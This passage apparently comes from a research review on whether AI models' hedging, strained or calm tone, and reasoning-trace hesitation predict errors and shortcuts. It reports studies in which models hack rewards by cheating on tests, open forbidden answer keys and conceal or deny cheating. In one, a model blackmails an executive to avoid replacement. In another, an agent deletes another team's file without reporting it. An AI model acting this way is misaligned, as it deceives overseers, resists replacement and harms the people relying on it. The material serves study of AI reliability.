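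The same study reduced this bias by adjusting the reward models, which then scored hedged wrong answers higher and recognised hedged right answers more often. The adjusted models favoured hedging in general, but more strongly when their confidence in the answer was low. Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their commercial assistants, so it is hard to say how much this bias affects the products people use.

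It is also unclear how much useful hedging models do before post-training. *MetaFaith* measured faithfulness in the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 on this measure. With no instruction to hedge, the pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.47. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model built from it scored 0.40 after learning from example answers, 0.40 after training on preferences, and 0.38 after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. So most of the drop came before any preference training, and the pretrained model was no better than one that never hedged. With the best of several prompts asking for hedges, the three stages scored 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55. If anything, later training made the model slightly better at following an instruction to hedge.

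### Asking for faithful hedges

The easiest remedy leaves the model unchanged. *MetaFaith* uses a language model to write system prompts (instructions that apply to a whole conversation) that tell the assistant to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. In tests on 14 models and ten sets of questions, these prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request for hedges 83% of the time.

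This prompting method needs no training data, so developers can use it on any model that follows instructions, and the researchers used one prompt across all their question sets. But Liu and Cohan had earlier found that a similar prompt made the model's internal confidence more alike across different hedges, which suggests that the method mainly changes how doubtful the answers sound overall. The prompts also seem to make answers slightly less accurate. In a later comparison on two small models, accuracy fell by 3 points on one and 4 on the other.

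Prompts and other methods meant to match a model's confidence to its accuracy can make the model less faithful. One prompt, which asks a model to list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.21 on questions about people and works.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own disagreement

Eikema and colleagues developed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains a model on its own answers with hedges added. For each question, they sample ten answers from the model and calculate, for each answer, the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. They then convert this share into a hedge using a table based on studies of how people interpret hedging words.

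A model asked ten times when a bridge opened might answer 1932 seven times and 1930 three times. Each "1932" matches six of the other nine answers, which gives it a confidence of 0.67, or "likely" in the table. Each "1930" matches two of the other nine, which gives it 0.22, or "unlikely". The training data for this question therefore contains seven statements that the bridge likely opened in 1932 and three that it is unlikely to have opened in 1930. Fine-tuning on thousands of such questions trains the model to choose the hedge as it writes, without sampling other answers first.

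The method needs a list of questions but not their correct answers. Eikema and colleagues used 5,654 questions about people and works. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on a single processor. Training raised the faithfulness of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to hedge, without this training, gave 0.58. After training, faithfulness reached 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points across the three sets.

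The trained model also called its own answer "impossible" on 33.9% of the questions about people and works, and "almost impossible" on another 20.3%. If a user asks who directed a film and the model replies that it is impossible that a certain person did, the user will read this as a denial, not as the model's best guess. The measure counts this wording as faithful because the model almost never repeated the answer. "I don't know" would be clearer for answers this uncertain.

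This kind of fine-tuning changes how the model words its answers and is designed not to change the answers themselves. The hedges can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as agreement among the model's repeated answers does, and that agreement can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Eikema and colleagues also warn that the model can still be confidently wrong.

### Rewarding faithful confidence

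*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes training with rewards instead of examples. The model writes several answers to each question and gives a confidence number for every sentence. It earns a higher reward when each number closely matches the agreement among its answers. The reward also depends on whether the answer is right, how well its confidence is calibrated against the truth, and whether it follows the format. Training makes answers that score above their group's average more likely.

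They then add a second task. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its confidence numbers were faithful, and the researchers compute

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three of an answer's four numbers fall within the tolerance, the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.95, Z is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. When an answer is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the difference by 1 + Z, here 1.96. Such answers therefore influence training more when the model also predicted their faithfulness accurately.

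Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions about people and works and tested them on ten tasks, including mathematics and science. The table gives average faithfulness, then accuracy, for two small models. It uses a revised faithfulness score that depends less on how a model's confidence is distributed.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No special method | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
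| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 / 28% | 0.63 / 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 / 31% | 0.67 / 38% |
| Rewards without the self-prediction | 0.77 / 40% | 0.51 / 59% |
| Rewards with the self-prediction | 0.84 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |

The new method scored above 0.80 on every task, so faithfulness carried over well to unfamiliar questions. The average was nearly the same when the training used mathematics problems instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with the *MetaFaith* prompt.

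The self-prediction mattered far more for Qwen than for Llama. With plain rewards, Qwen's faithfulness ended slightly below its starting point. For training, the researchers used the questions on which the model had rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness was still 0.76, but its accuracy dropped to 23%.

Liu and colleagues say the gains from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning are mostly limited to tasks like the one used for training, but their scores only partly support this. Qwen scored 0.57 on the training task and at least 0.66 on eight of the other nine. Qwen's large loss of accuracy is a more serious objection to the method, but it didn't appear in Llama or in the original experiments.

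Greater faithfulness didn't always come with better warnings of error. In Llama, adding the self-prediction raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84, meaning the confidence the model stated matched its internal confidence more closely. But its internal confidence became a less accurate guide to whether it was right, as its Brier score rose from 0.20 to 0.26 (lower is better).

After the first model gives its numbers, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer with matching hedges, adapted to the reader and the style. The rewritten answers scored almost as well as the numbers, and human judges found them more natural than the output of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in 98% of comparisons. This is a practical way to produce an informative tone, but because the tone is translated from a number, a company could change how cautious its assistant sounds by editing the table of phrases.

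### Rewarding confidence that matches the truth

The remaining approach compares stated confidence with the right answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from a common way of training models to reason, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtract the Brier score, the squared gap between q and the outcome:

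reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 if it is right and 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 if it is wrong.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

p × [1 − (q − 1)²] + (1 − p) × [−q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is a loss that is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. For the question with a 30% chance, stating 30% yields an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% yields 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27. A model that states p receives p² on average, which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors giving the best answer available. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that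 was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

This reward gives the model no reason to withhold a guess, unlike a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. The model can answer the question and say that it is 30% sure.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on those questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics and science. Each cell shows accuracy, calibration error and AUROC.

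| Training | HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The middle row is what we would expect from a model that always says it is 100% sure. At 63% accuracy, such a model would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5. But the token probabilities of the model in that row separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA with an AUROC of 0.72. They contained useful information about its errors that its stated confidence didn't convey, because the reward ignored stated confidence.

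Adding the Brier score improved discrimination as well as the average level of confidence. A model could have removed nearly all its calibration error on HotpotQA by stating 62% for every question, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.5. On the unfamiliar sets, AUROC was almost as high as on HotpotQA, but calibration error was seven times higher. The model could still rank its answers there, but its percentages were often too high. It also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

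Results were weaker when the researchers trained on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on unfamiliar tasks. Showing the model examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty beforehand raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.66, but accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The method also makes answers longer, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. On HotpotQA, this took 249 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the model that learned from right answers only. Skipping the analysis cut the length to 113 tokens but raised calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

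The main drawback of the Brier reward is that it requires known correct answers. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning doesn't, but it can only train a model to express uncertainty already present in the model. The Brier reward can lower a model's confidence on kinds of question it often gets wrong, even if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It is the only one of these methods that could, in principle, warn users of consistent errors, but the experiments don't report results for such errors separately. The experiments also train models to state confidence as percentages, which would need to be converted into hedges to affect the tone.

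### Whether the hedges survive later training

All these experiments measure the model soon after its calibration training, or while the special prompt is in use. A commercial assistant usually goes through further rounds of training for other purposes, and some of these affect hedging directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises hedges so that a model can't get a high score from its automated judge by being vague about everything. It sets a limit on uncertain phrases that rises with the length of the caption. Each phrase over the limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The method doesn't check whether the model had reason to doubt a claim, so it penalises useful hedges as much as unnecessary ones.

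The effect on users depends on which hedges later training removes or adds. In the earlier example, a model gets 25 of 100 answers wrong and hedges on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so half of its hedged answers are wrong. If later training removes half of the hedges at random, the rates fall to 30% and 10%. Half of the hedged answers are still wrong, but the share of errors among unhedged answers rises from 14% to 21%. If later training instead rewards a modest tone, the model might add hedges to a random half of the originally unhedged answers. It would then hedge on 80% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. The number of hedged answers would rise from 30 to 65, and only 31% of them would be wrong.

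Faithful Uncertainty Tuning matches a model's hedges to how consistently it gives the same answer at the time of tuning. Those hedges may no longer fit if later training adds new facts or makes the model repeat one answer more often. A reward for calibrated confidence keeps adjusting the model's stated confidence as long as the reward remains part of training. Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may be one reason their method carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

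Such a reward is easiest to keep in training when a program can check the answers. For advice, essays and many other requests, training relies more on human raters and reward models, which tend to give hedged answers lower scores. A model could therefore learn to express uncertainty on factual questions but leave it out when giving advice.

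## What a strained tone says about errors and shortcuts

Hedges express doubt, so they do little to warn users about shortcuts. A model that has found a trick for passing the tests may have no doubt that the tests will pass. A strained tone seems a better warning sign. People take shortcuts when they are desperate, and their desperation often shows in their tone. If models learned both habits from human writing, a frustrated or pleading tone would give users a reason to check the work.

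Some widely shared incidents fit this picture. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) cites a 2025 news report that Google's assistant Gemini had deleted an entire project after what looked like a crisis of self-worth. The study's online summary, which has the same title, mentions Gemini uninstalling itself and repeatedly declaring failure. Google said in August 2025 that it was working on a fix. But people share such incidents because they are dramatic, and they are less likely to share one in which a model deletes a project in a calm tone. These stories therefore can't show whether models that sound strained do more damage than models that sound calm.

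### Desperation inside Claude

In Anthropic's study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the activity of their 171 emotion directions across a large collection of documents and confirmed that each was most active on passages about the matching emotion. They then tracked the "desperate" direction during the coding task with the list of numbers. Its activity was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests.

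The model writes its final report after the tests pass, when the desperation direction is already less active. Anthropic describes the emotion directions as mostly local, meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is writing or about to write, not a lasting mood. So even if desperation always showed in the wording, a user who read only the final report could easily miss it.

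The direction also became active for reasons other than the temptation to cheat, such as when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget deep into a coding session, or when it read other people's desperate emails.

On a set of similar impossible tasks, steering with "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking from 5% to 70%, according to Jhaveri and colleagues, while steering with "calm" lowered it. Turning "calm" down also made the model cheat more, and this showed in its writing. The model broke into capital letters, asked "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" and celebrated when the tests passed. Turning "desperate" up increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. This suggests that what makes the model take shortcuts is at least partly separate from what makes it sound upset.

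A single scale from calm to upset would also mix up emotions that have opposite effects. In another test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, though Anthropic notes that the released version rarely does this. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, according to Jhaveri and colleagues. Steering it away from "nervous" also raised the rate, as if the model had become less hesitant. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail too, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. In a situation like this, a nervous tone might be a good sign and a desperate one a bad sign.

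Post-training may also have weakened the emotions that are easiest to see. Anthropic found that the emotion directions come from pretraining but that post-training changes how active they are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and high-intensity emotions such as "exasperated" less active. Readers would probably notice exasperation sooner than reflectiveness.

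Most of this evidence comes from steering, which can exaggerate what a state does in ordinary use. Soligo and colleagues produced strain without steering, just by telling models they were wrong.

### Strain as a response to rejection

Soligo and colleagues asked nine models questions and rejected every answer, up to seven times in a row. Half of the 4,000 responses per model came from short conversations about impossible number puzzles. In one puzzle, they asked the model to reach 156 using 4, 6, 25 and 100, without producing 150 along the way, and assured it that a solution existed. Other conversations began with simple factual questions, matters of opinion or requests from real users. Most rejections were neutral, but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

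Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative passage in each response and scored it from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, giving up in frustration 3 or 4, and an incoherent breakdown 9 or 10. Scores of 5 or more counted as high frustration. Repeated attempts didn't count as frustration unless the wording was also emotional. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of the responses, 78% of its scores were within a point of the originals.

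Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave high-frustration responses 35% of the time on average, and more than 70% of the time by the end of the eight-turn conversations. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families stayed below 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiraled into self-criticism but stayed coherent, while Gemma's responses sometimes ended in broken sentences and rows of crying emoji.

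All the models failed the impossible puzzles, the calm ones as well as Gemma. In its most negative passage about a puzzle, GPT-5.2 wrote that every expression it had given so far was wrong. That statement gave the user more information than Gemma's anguish did, through its content rather than its tone.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral replies such as "Continue" or "Okay". Frustration then stayed flat, averaging about 1.7 on the puzzles and 0.2 on ordinary requests, and hardly any response reached 5. The puzzles were still impossible, so failure didn't produce the strain without a user's rejection.

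Users' rejections could also make the model sound strained when it was probably right. In one conversation, a user asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. After the user rejected its answers several times, Gemma agreed with them and wrote that it was "incredibly frustrated" with itself for its repeated errors.

In a chat, a strained reply mostly shows that the user keeps rejecting the model's answers, which the user already knows. It could be more informative when the rejections come from a test suite or another program that the user isn't watching.

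A reply may also sound desperate partly because the previous one did. When Soligo and colleagues removed Gemma's earlier replies from the conversation but kept the rejections, about 14% of its responses to the puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the replies stayed in.

In a follow-up study, Neil Shah extended the test on Gemma to 20 rejections. Average frustration on mathematics problems rose from about 1 to 8. Shah also rewrote the model's earlier replies in a calm tone partway through, but frustration was high again within five to seven turns. Encouraging rejections, such as telling the model it was getting closer, lowered frustration at first. But in the conversations that lasted all 20 turns, frustration ended up higher than with neutral rejections.

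Shah's system prompt also gave the model a command that would supposedly delete it, to use if it became too frustrated. By the 20th turn, Gemma had used the command in 49% of conversations about mathematics and 36% of those that began with ordinary requests. It almost never used it when the user accepted its answers. Late in these conversations, its wording often became more procedural than emotional. It called itself "this unit" and treated its deletion as a matter for a shutdown ticket. A user watching only for emotional outbursts might not have recognised this as a worse stage of the same process.

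### Comparing tone across models

Soligo and colleagues traced the difference between model families to post-training. Models without post-training don't respond normally to chat messages, so the researchers took 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses, cut them off partway, and had Claude paraphrase them to reduce the influence of Gemma's style. Versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo with and without post-training then each continued every response 50 times.

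The three pretrained models showed broadly similar frustration. Post-training raised it in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. When the researchers cut off puzzle answers after 20 tokens, before any emotion had appeared, post-trained Gemma showed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for pretrained Gemma and zero for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. On other questions, where the answers were cut off when emotion first appeared, pretrained OLMo had the highest rate of the three pretrained models, at 14%, so its later calm came from post-training.

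Changing Gemma's tone took very little data. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. To get calm answers from Gemma, they added reassurance to the prompts, such as a reminder that proving a puzzle impossible would also count as success. 10.5% of its responses still showed high frustration, so they kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 for frustration at every turn. They paired 280 calm responses with frustrated responses to the same puzzles and trained Gemma once on these pairs.

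The rate of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement carried over to other kinds of questions, although all the training pairs were about number puzzles. Scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm responses failed, and one version made frustration slightly worse, possibly because the model's answers became longer.

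The researchers chose the preferred answers for their tone rather than whether they were correct. In one of them, Gemma calmly reviewed its failed solution, 100 + 25 + 6 + (4 × 2), and attributed the failure to an addition error, but missed that the puzzle doesn't supply a 2.

A user who switched from the original Gemma to the retrained one would notice a much calmer assistant, but this wouldn't mean its answers had become more accurate. The benchmark scores hadn't improved, and the puzzles were still impossible. Differences in tone between companies' models are just as hard to interpret, because a strained reply is routine for Gemma when its answers are repeatedly rejected but very unusual for Claude or GPT.

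If a model rarely sounds strained, a strained tone could be a more specific warning, but it can't help users find many errors. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its replies and sounds strained in 1%. Even if every strained reply were wrong, only one in ten wrong replies would sound strained.

The training could have hidden Gemma's frustration without reducing it internally, so the researchers first checked for this by training only some of the model's 62 layers. Training only layers 40 onwards did little, but training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them. If the training had changed only how the model expressed its state, we might expect training the final layers to be enough.

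They also measured how strongly the activations in each layer pointed towards about 1,200 tokens for emotions such as anger and sadness, compared with ordinary conversations. In one conversation that ended in a breakdown, the original model's anger reading reached 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. The retrained model's negative emotion readings on the same text never went above 0.2. Across 12 frustrated conversations, the highest reading in any layer was about 1.5 for the original model and 0.5 for the retrained one. In the original model, these readings rose before the first emotional words appeared, so the tone lagged behind the internal state.

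This is reasonable evidence that the internal state changed too. However, Soligo and colleagues note that hidden emotions would be hard to detect reliably, because researchers have little except the text to check their readings against. The retrained model also didn't always recover from distress already under way. When it had to continue an extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration.

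Shah reduced the strain with a different method, training Gemma to answer after many rejections as calmly as it would answer a fresh question. High frustration at the 20th turn fell to zero. In one example, after 13 rejections, the original model announced its own shutdown, while the retrained model was still correctly explaining that if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs $0.05.

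### Whether strain predicts rule-breaking

Soligo and colleagues measured tone but didn't test whether frustrated models take more shortcuts. Jhaveri and colleagues measured both tone and shortcuts in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote 72 scenarios in which the model received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit.

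Gemma misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common.

The researchers then checked whether signs of frustration or desperation in the reply just before each opportunity predicted misbehaviour. They measured both with probes, and had Claude Sonnet 5 score how frustrated the text sounded. After they adjusted for the number of rejections, a reading one standard deviation higher on either probe went with odds of misbehaviour about 1.31 times as high (a log-odds increase of 0.27), so a 50% chance would become about 57%. The frustration score for the text didn't predict misbehaviour.

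Before opening one answer key, for example, Gemma wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would now use the file-reading tool. A user who read this closely would learn about the shortcut from the content, but the tone is that of someone following a procedure.

The probes were not strong predictors either. If their readings follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad behaviour, an effect of this size corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.58, not far above chance. A strained tone added nothing once the number of rejections was known. But rejection raised both frustration in the text and rule-breaking, so tone could still be a useful clue for someone who couldn't see the rejections.

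In a separate set of conversations, impossible puzzles with seven rejections raised the text's average frustration score from 3.1 to 5.8, but the frustration probe's reading didn't change significantly. When the user then asked an unrelated question about a refrigerator, the text's score dropped to nearly zero, although the model's ratings of its own negative mood stayed high. Someone who asked a new question after a bad session would therefore see no sign of it in the model's tone.

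These results come from one model, Gemma, which may be unrepresentative. Jhaveri and colleagues cite another study of seven models in which Gemma was one of only two without a robust link between hidden positive or negative states and choices, so internal states might predict behaviour better in other models. The link between the probes and misbehaviour also comes from a secondary analysis, and the researchers added some of its controls as they went along.

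Steering didn't reproduce the effect either. Steering Gemma with the "desperation" direction lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, and a random direction of the same size lowered it by 4.2. In Claude, similar steering had greatly increased reward hacking. The researchers steered Gemma only slightly, so this is only weak evidence that desperation doesn't cause the misbehaviour. The probes and the misbehaviour may both respond to something else in the conversation.

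Rejection didn't make Gemma worse at noticing and fixing arithmetic mistakes. So in this test, the conditions that made the model sound strained led to more of one kind of shortcut but not to more errors.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to reduce frustration by fine-tuning Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, narrated calmly, and 1,500 examples in which it found and fixed a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points on the ten-point scale. Training on solutions with neutral narration reduced it by 1.20 points, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two tones.

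To check whether training had changed more than the tone, the researchers gave the original and retrained models identical conversations, each containing seven rejections. The version trained on neutral narration misbehaved 48% of the time, compared with 65% for the original, and its probe readings for frustration and desperation were lower. But it also misbehaved less than the original after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement did not come from handling rejection better.

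Training Gemma to have a joyful character cut misbehaviour on these conversations even further, by 29 points. But in another test, this version caught only 24.5% of planted errors, while the original caught 40.5%. Its cheerful tone came with fewer shortcuts but more missed errors, so users couldn't treat that tone as a general sign of reliability.

### Strained and calm shortcuts

The table shows an observed case for each combination of tone and behaviour, drawn from work by Anthropic, Soligo and colleagues, and Jhaveri and colleagues.

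| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Strained tone** | Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheats on coding tests amid outbursts in capital letters, after researchers turn down its "calm" direction | Gemma 3 27B apologises, despairs and gives up on an impossible puzzle |
| **Calm tone** | Gemma 3 27B opens a forbidden answer key after explaining that logical approaches have failed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 works through an impossible puzzle and marks steps that break the rules |

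The strained shortcut best fits the human stereotype, but it is the only case in the table that required steering. The calm shortcut happened in response to ordinary rejections.

These cases show that each combination can occur, but not how often. To know how much a strained tone should worry a user, we would need to count all four combinations in the same model under normal conditions. The two combinations for Gemma also come from different experiments, so we can't use them to calculate a likelihood ratio.

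A model that takes a shortcut in a calm tone may not disclose it as openly as Gemma did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### What a calm tone means when cheating is common

How much a calm tone should reassure users depends partly on how often the model cheats. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared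 storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

The tracker doesn't measure tone, so suppose for illustration that every model sounds strained in 30% of the runs in which it cheats and 10% of the runs in which it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, which makes strain a better warning than the hedges that Sadi, Tasin and colleagues measured. If a model cheats in a share c of its runs, the chance that it cheated in a calm run is:

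P(cheated | calm) = 0.7c / (0.7c + 0.9(1 − c))

The table applies this formula, and the matching one for strained runs, to four of Gray Swan's rates.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance it cheated, if calm | Chance it cheated, if strained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 6.3% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 57% | 84% |

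Under these assumptions, a calm run by Gemini 3.8 Flash is more than 20 times as likely to involve cheating as a strained run by GPT-6.2 Astra. A user would learn much more from knowing which model did the work than from its tone.

A strained tone would be a poor warning sign of cheating in a model that rarely cheats. In 1,000 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in eight and sound strained in two or three of those. It would also sound strained in about 99 honest runs. A user who investigated every strained run would check about 100 runs to find two or three that involved cheating, and would miss the other five or six.

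A calm tone offers little reassurance when a model often cheats. Suppose a user of Gemini 3.8 Flash wanted a calm run to have at most a 5% chance of involving cheating. If 10% of honest runs sounded strained, the model would have to sound strained in about 97% of the runs in which it cheated. That looks unrealistic, since Anthropic and Jhaveri et al. both observed models cheating while sounding composed.

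Gray Swan's rates are averages over its own scenarios, and the same model may cheat much more or less often elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six frontier models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

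If tone worked as in the example above, a calm agent would have a 28% chance of having cheated in the first round and a 92% chance of having cheated after it saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Its final report might read the same in both cases, and a user who saw only that report wouldn't know what the agent had seen its teammates do.

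## Hesitation in the reasoning written before an answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is usually less polished than the answer, with phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me double-check" and abrupt changes of approach. One likely reason is that training mostly rewards the final answer, so it does less to make a trace sound confident than it does for a reply that human raters score. A trace might therefore keep hesitation that post-training removes from answers.

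### What "wait" does in a trace

A "wait" doesn't always express doubt. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer as the model reasons and finds that many uses of the word fall near a jump in this probability. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduces a new idea or a reconsideration. After it, the word tends to introduce a check, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". A count of every "wait" would therefore include routine checks as well as expressions of doubt.

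*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hesitation goes with internal uncertainty. The researchers trained probes to predict, from DeepSeek-R1's activations partway through a reasoning trace, which of four options the model would finally choose. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish in 215 of 522 traces. In those traces, the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation 2.0 times per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 times in the others. So hesitation does go with internal uncertainty, but more loosely than the study's abstract suggests when it says that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. The researchers also found no consistent link between the timing of a hesitation and a shift in the probe's output.

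A model can also write as if it were undecided when it isn't. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe stayed above 90% on the same option the whole time. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared when a model internally settles on an answer with when that answer appears in the text. Across nine models, the two matched on only 61.9% of steps.

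It is also unclear how much hesitating helps the model. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites work in which inserting "wait" into a model's output made it more accurate and less likely to go along with a user's mistakes. A "wait" inserted by software is not evidence of the model's doubt. However, *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing the internal signal behind changes of approach roughly halved the number of changes in several model families without affecting accuracy. Both results could be right, because an extra check may help when a model would otherwise stop too soon, even if many of its own changes of approach achieve nothing.

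Some hesitation is a learned habit. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B, both made by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on examples. Expressions of doubt appeared in 33.1% of traces from the version meant for long reasoning and in 1.0% of traces from the ordinary version. Neither version had gone through reinforcement learning, so the reasoning version probably learned its hesitant style from the examples.

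The habit also varies between companies. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, more than 95% of traces from the Qwen 3.5 models contained "wait", compared with 2.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Suppose a model writes "wait" in 95% of its traces and gets 20% of questions wrong. Even if all its wrong answers followed traces containing "wait", only 21% of the answers following such traces would be wrong. To get a useful warning from such a model, software would have to count how often "wait" appears in each trace or look for rarer words.

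### Predicting errors from words and length

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) examines which words in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are associated with wrong answers. The models answered questions from Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which both got about 70% right, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set on which both got about 9%. The words most closely tied to errors included "guess", "stuck" and "hard". On Omni-MATH, R1's accuracy was about 30% when its trace contained "guess", compared with 72.5% overall. Claude's fell less, from 69% to about 55%.

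One rule predicted that an answer was wrong if its reasoning trace contained any of the five words most strongly linked to wrong answers. It did better than the models' stated confidence. The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with the actual results, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rule scored 0.31 on Omni-MATH and 0.22 on Humanity's Last Exam, while stated confidence scored 0.07 and 0.09. The researchers seem to have chosen the words using the same traces they tested the rule on, which probably inflates its scores.

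The study also used another model to score the emotional tone of each trace. On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest when the tone stayed steady or became slightly more positive. On the harder set, tone didn't predict accuracy. Claude's traces tended to become more positive and R1's slightly more negative, although the two models were about equally accurate.

The length of the reasoning is an even simpler signal. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median trace behind a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace behind a right one, depending on the benchmark, though the two groups overlapped a lot. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested length on six models built from Qwen2.5 and ten sets of questions. For every model, the average AUROC for length was within two or three points of the average for stated confidence.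 Adding the two signals together gave the best results in 110 of 120 tests on the larger models.

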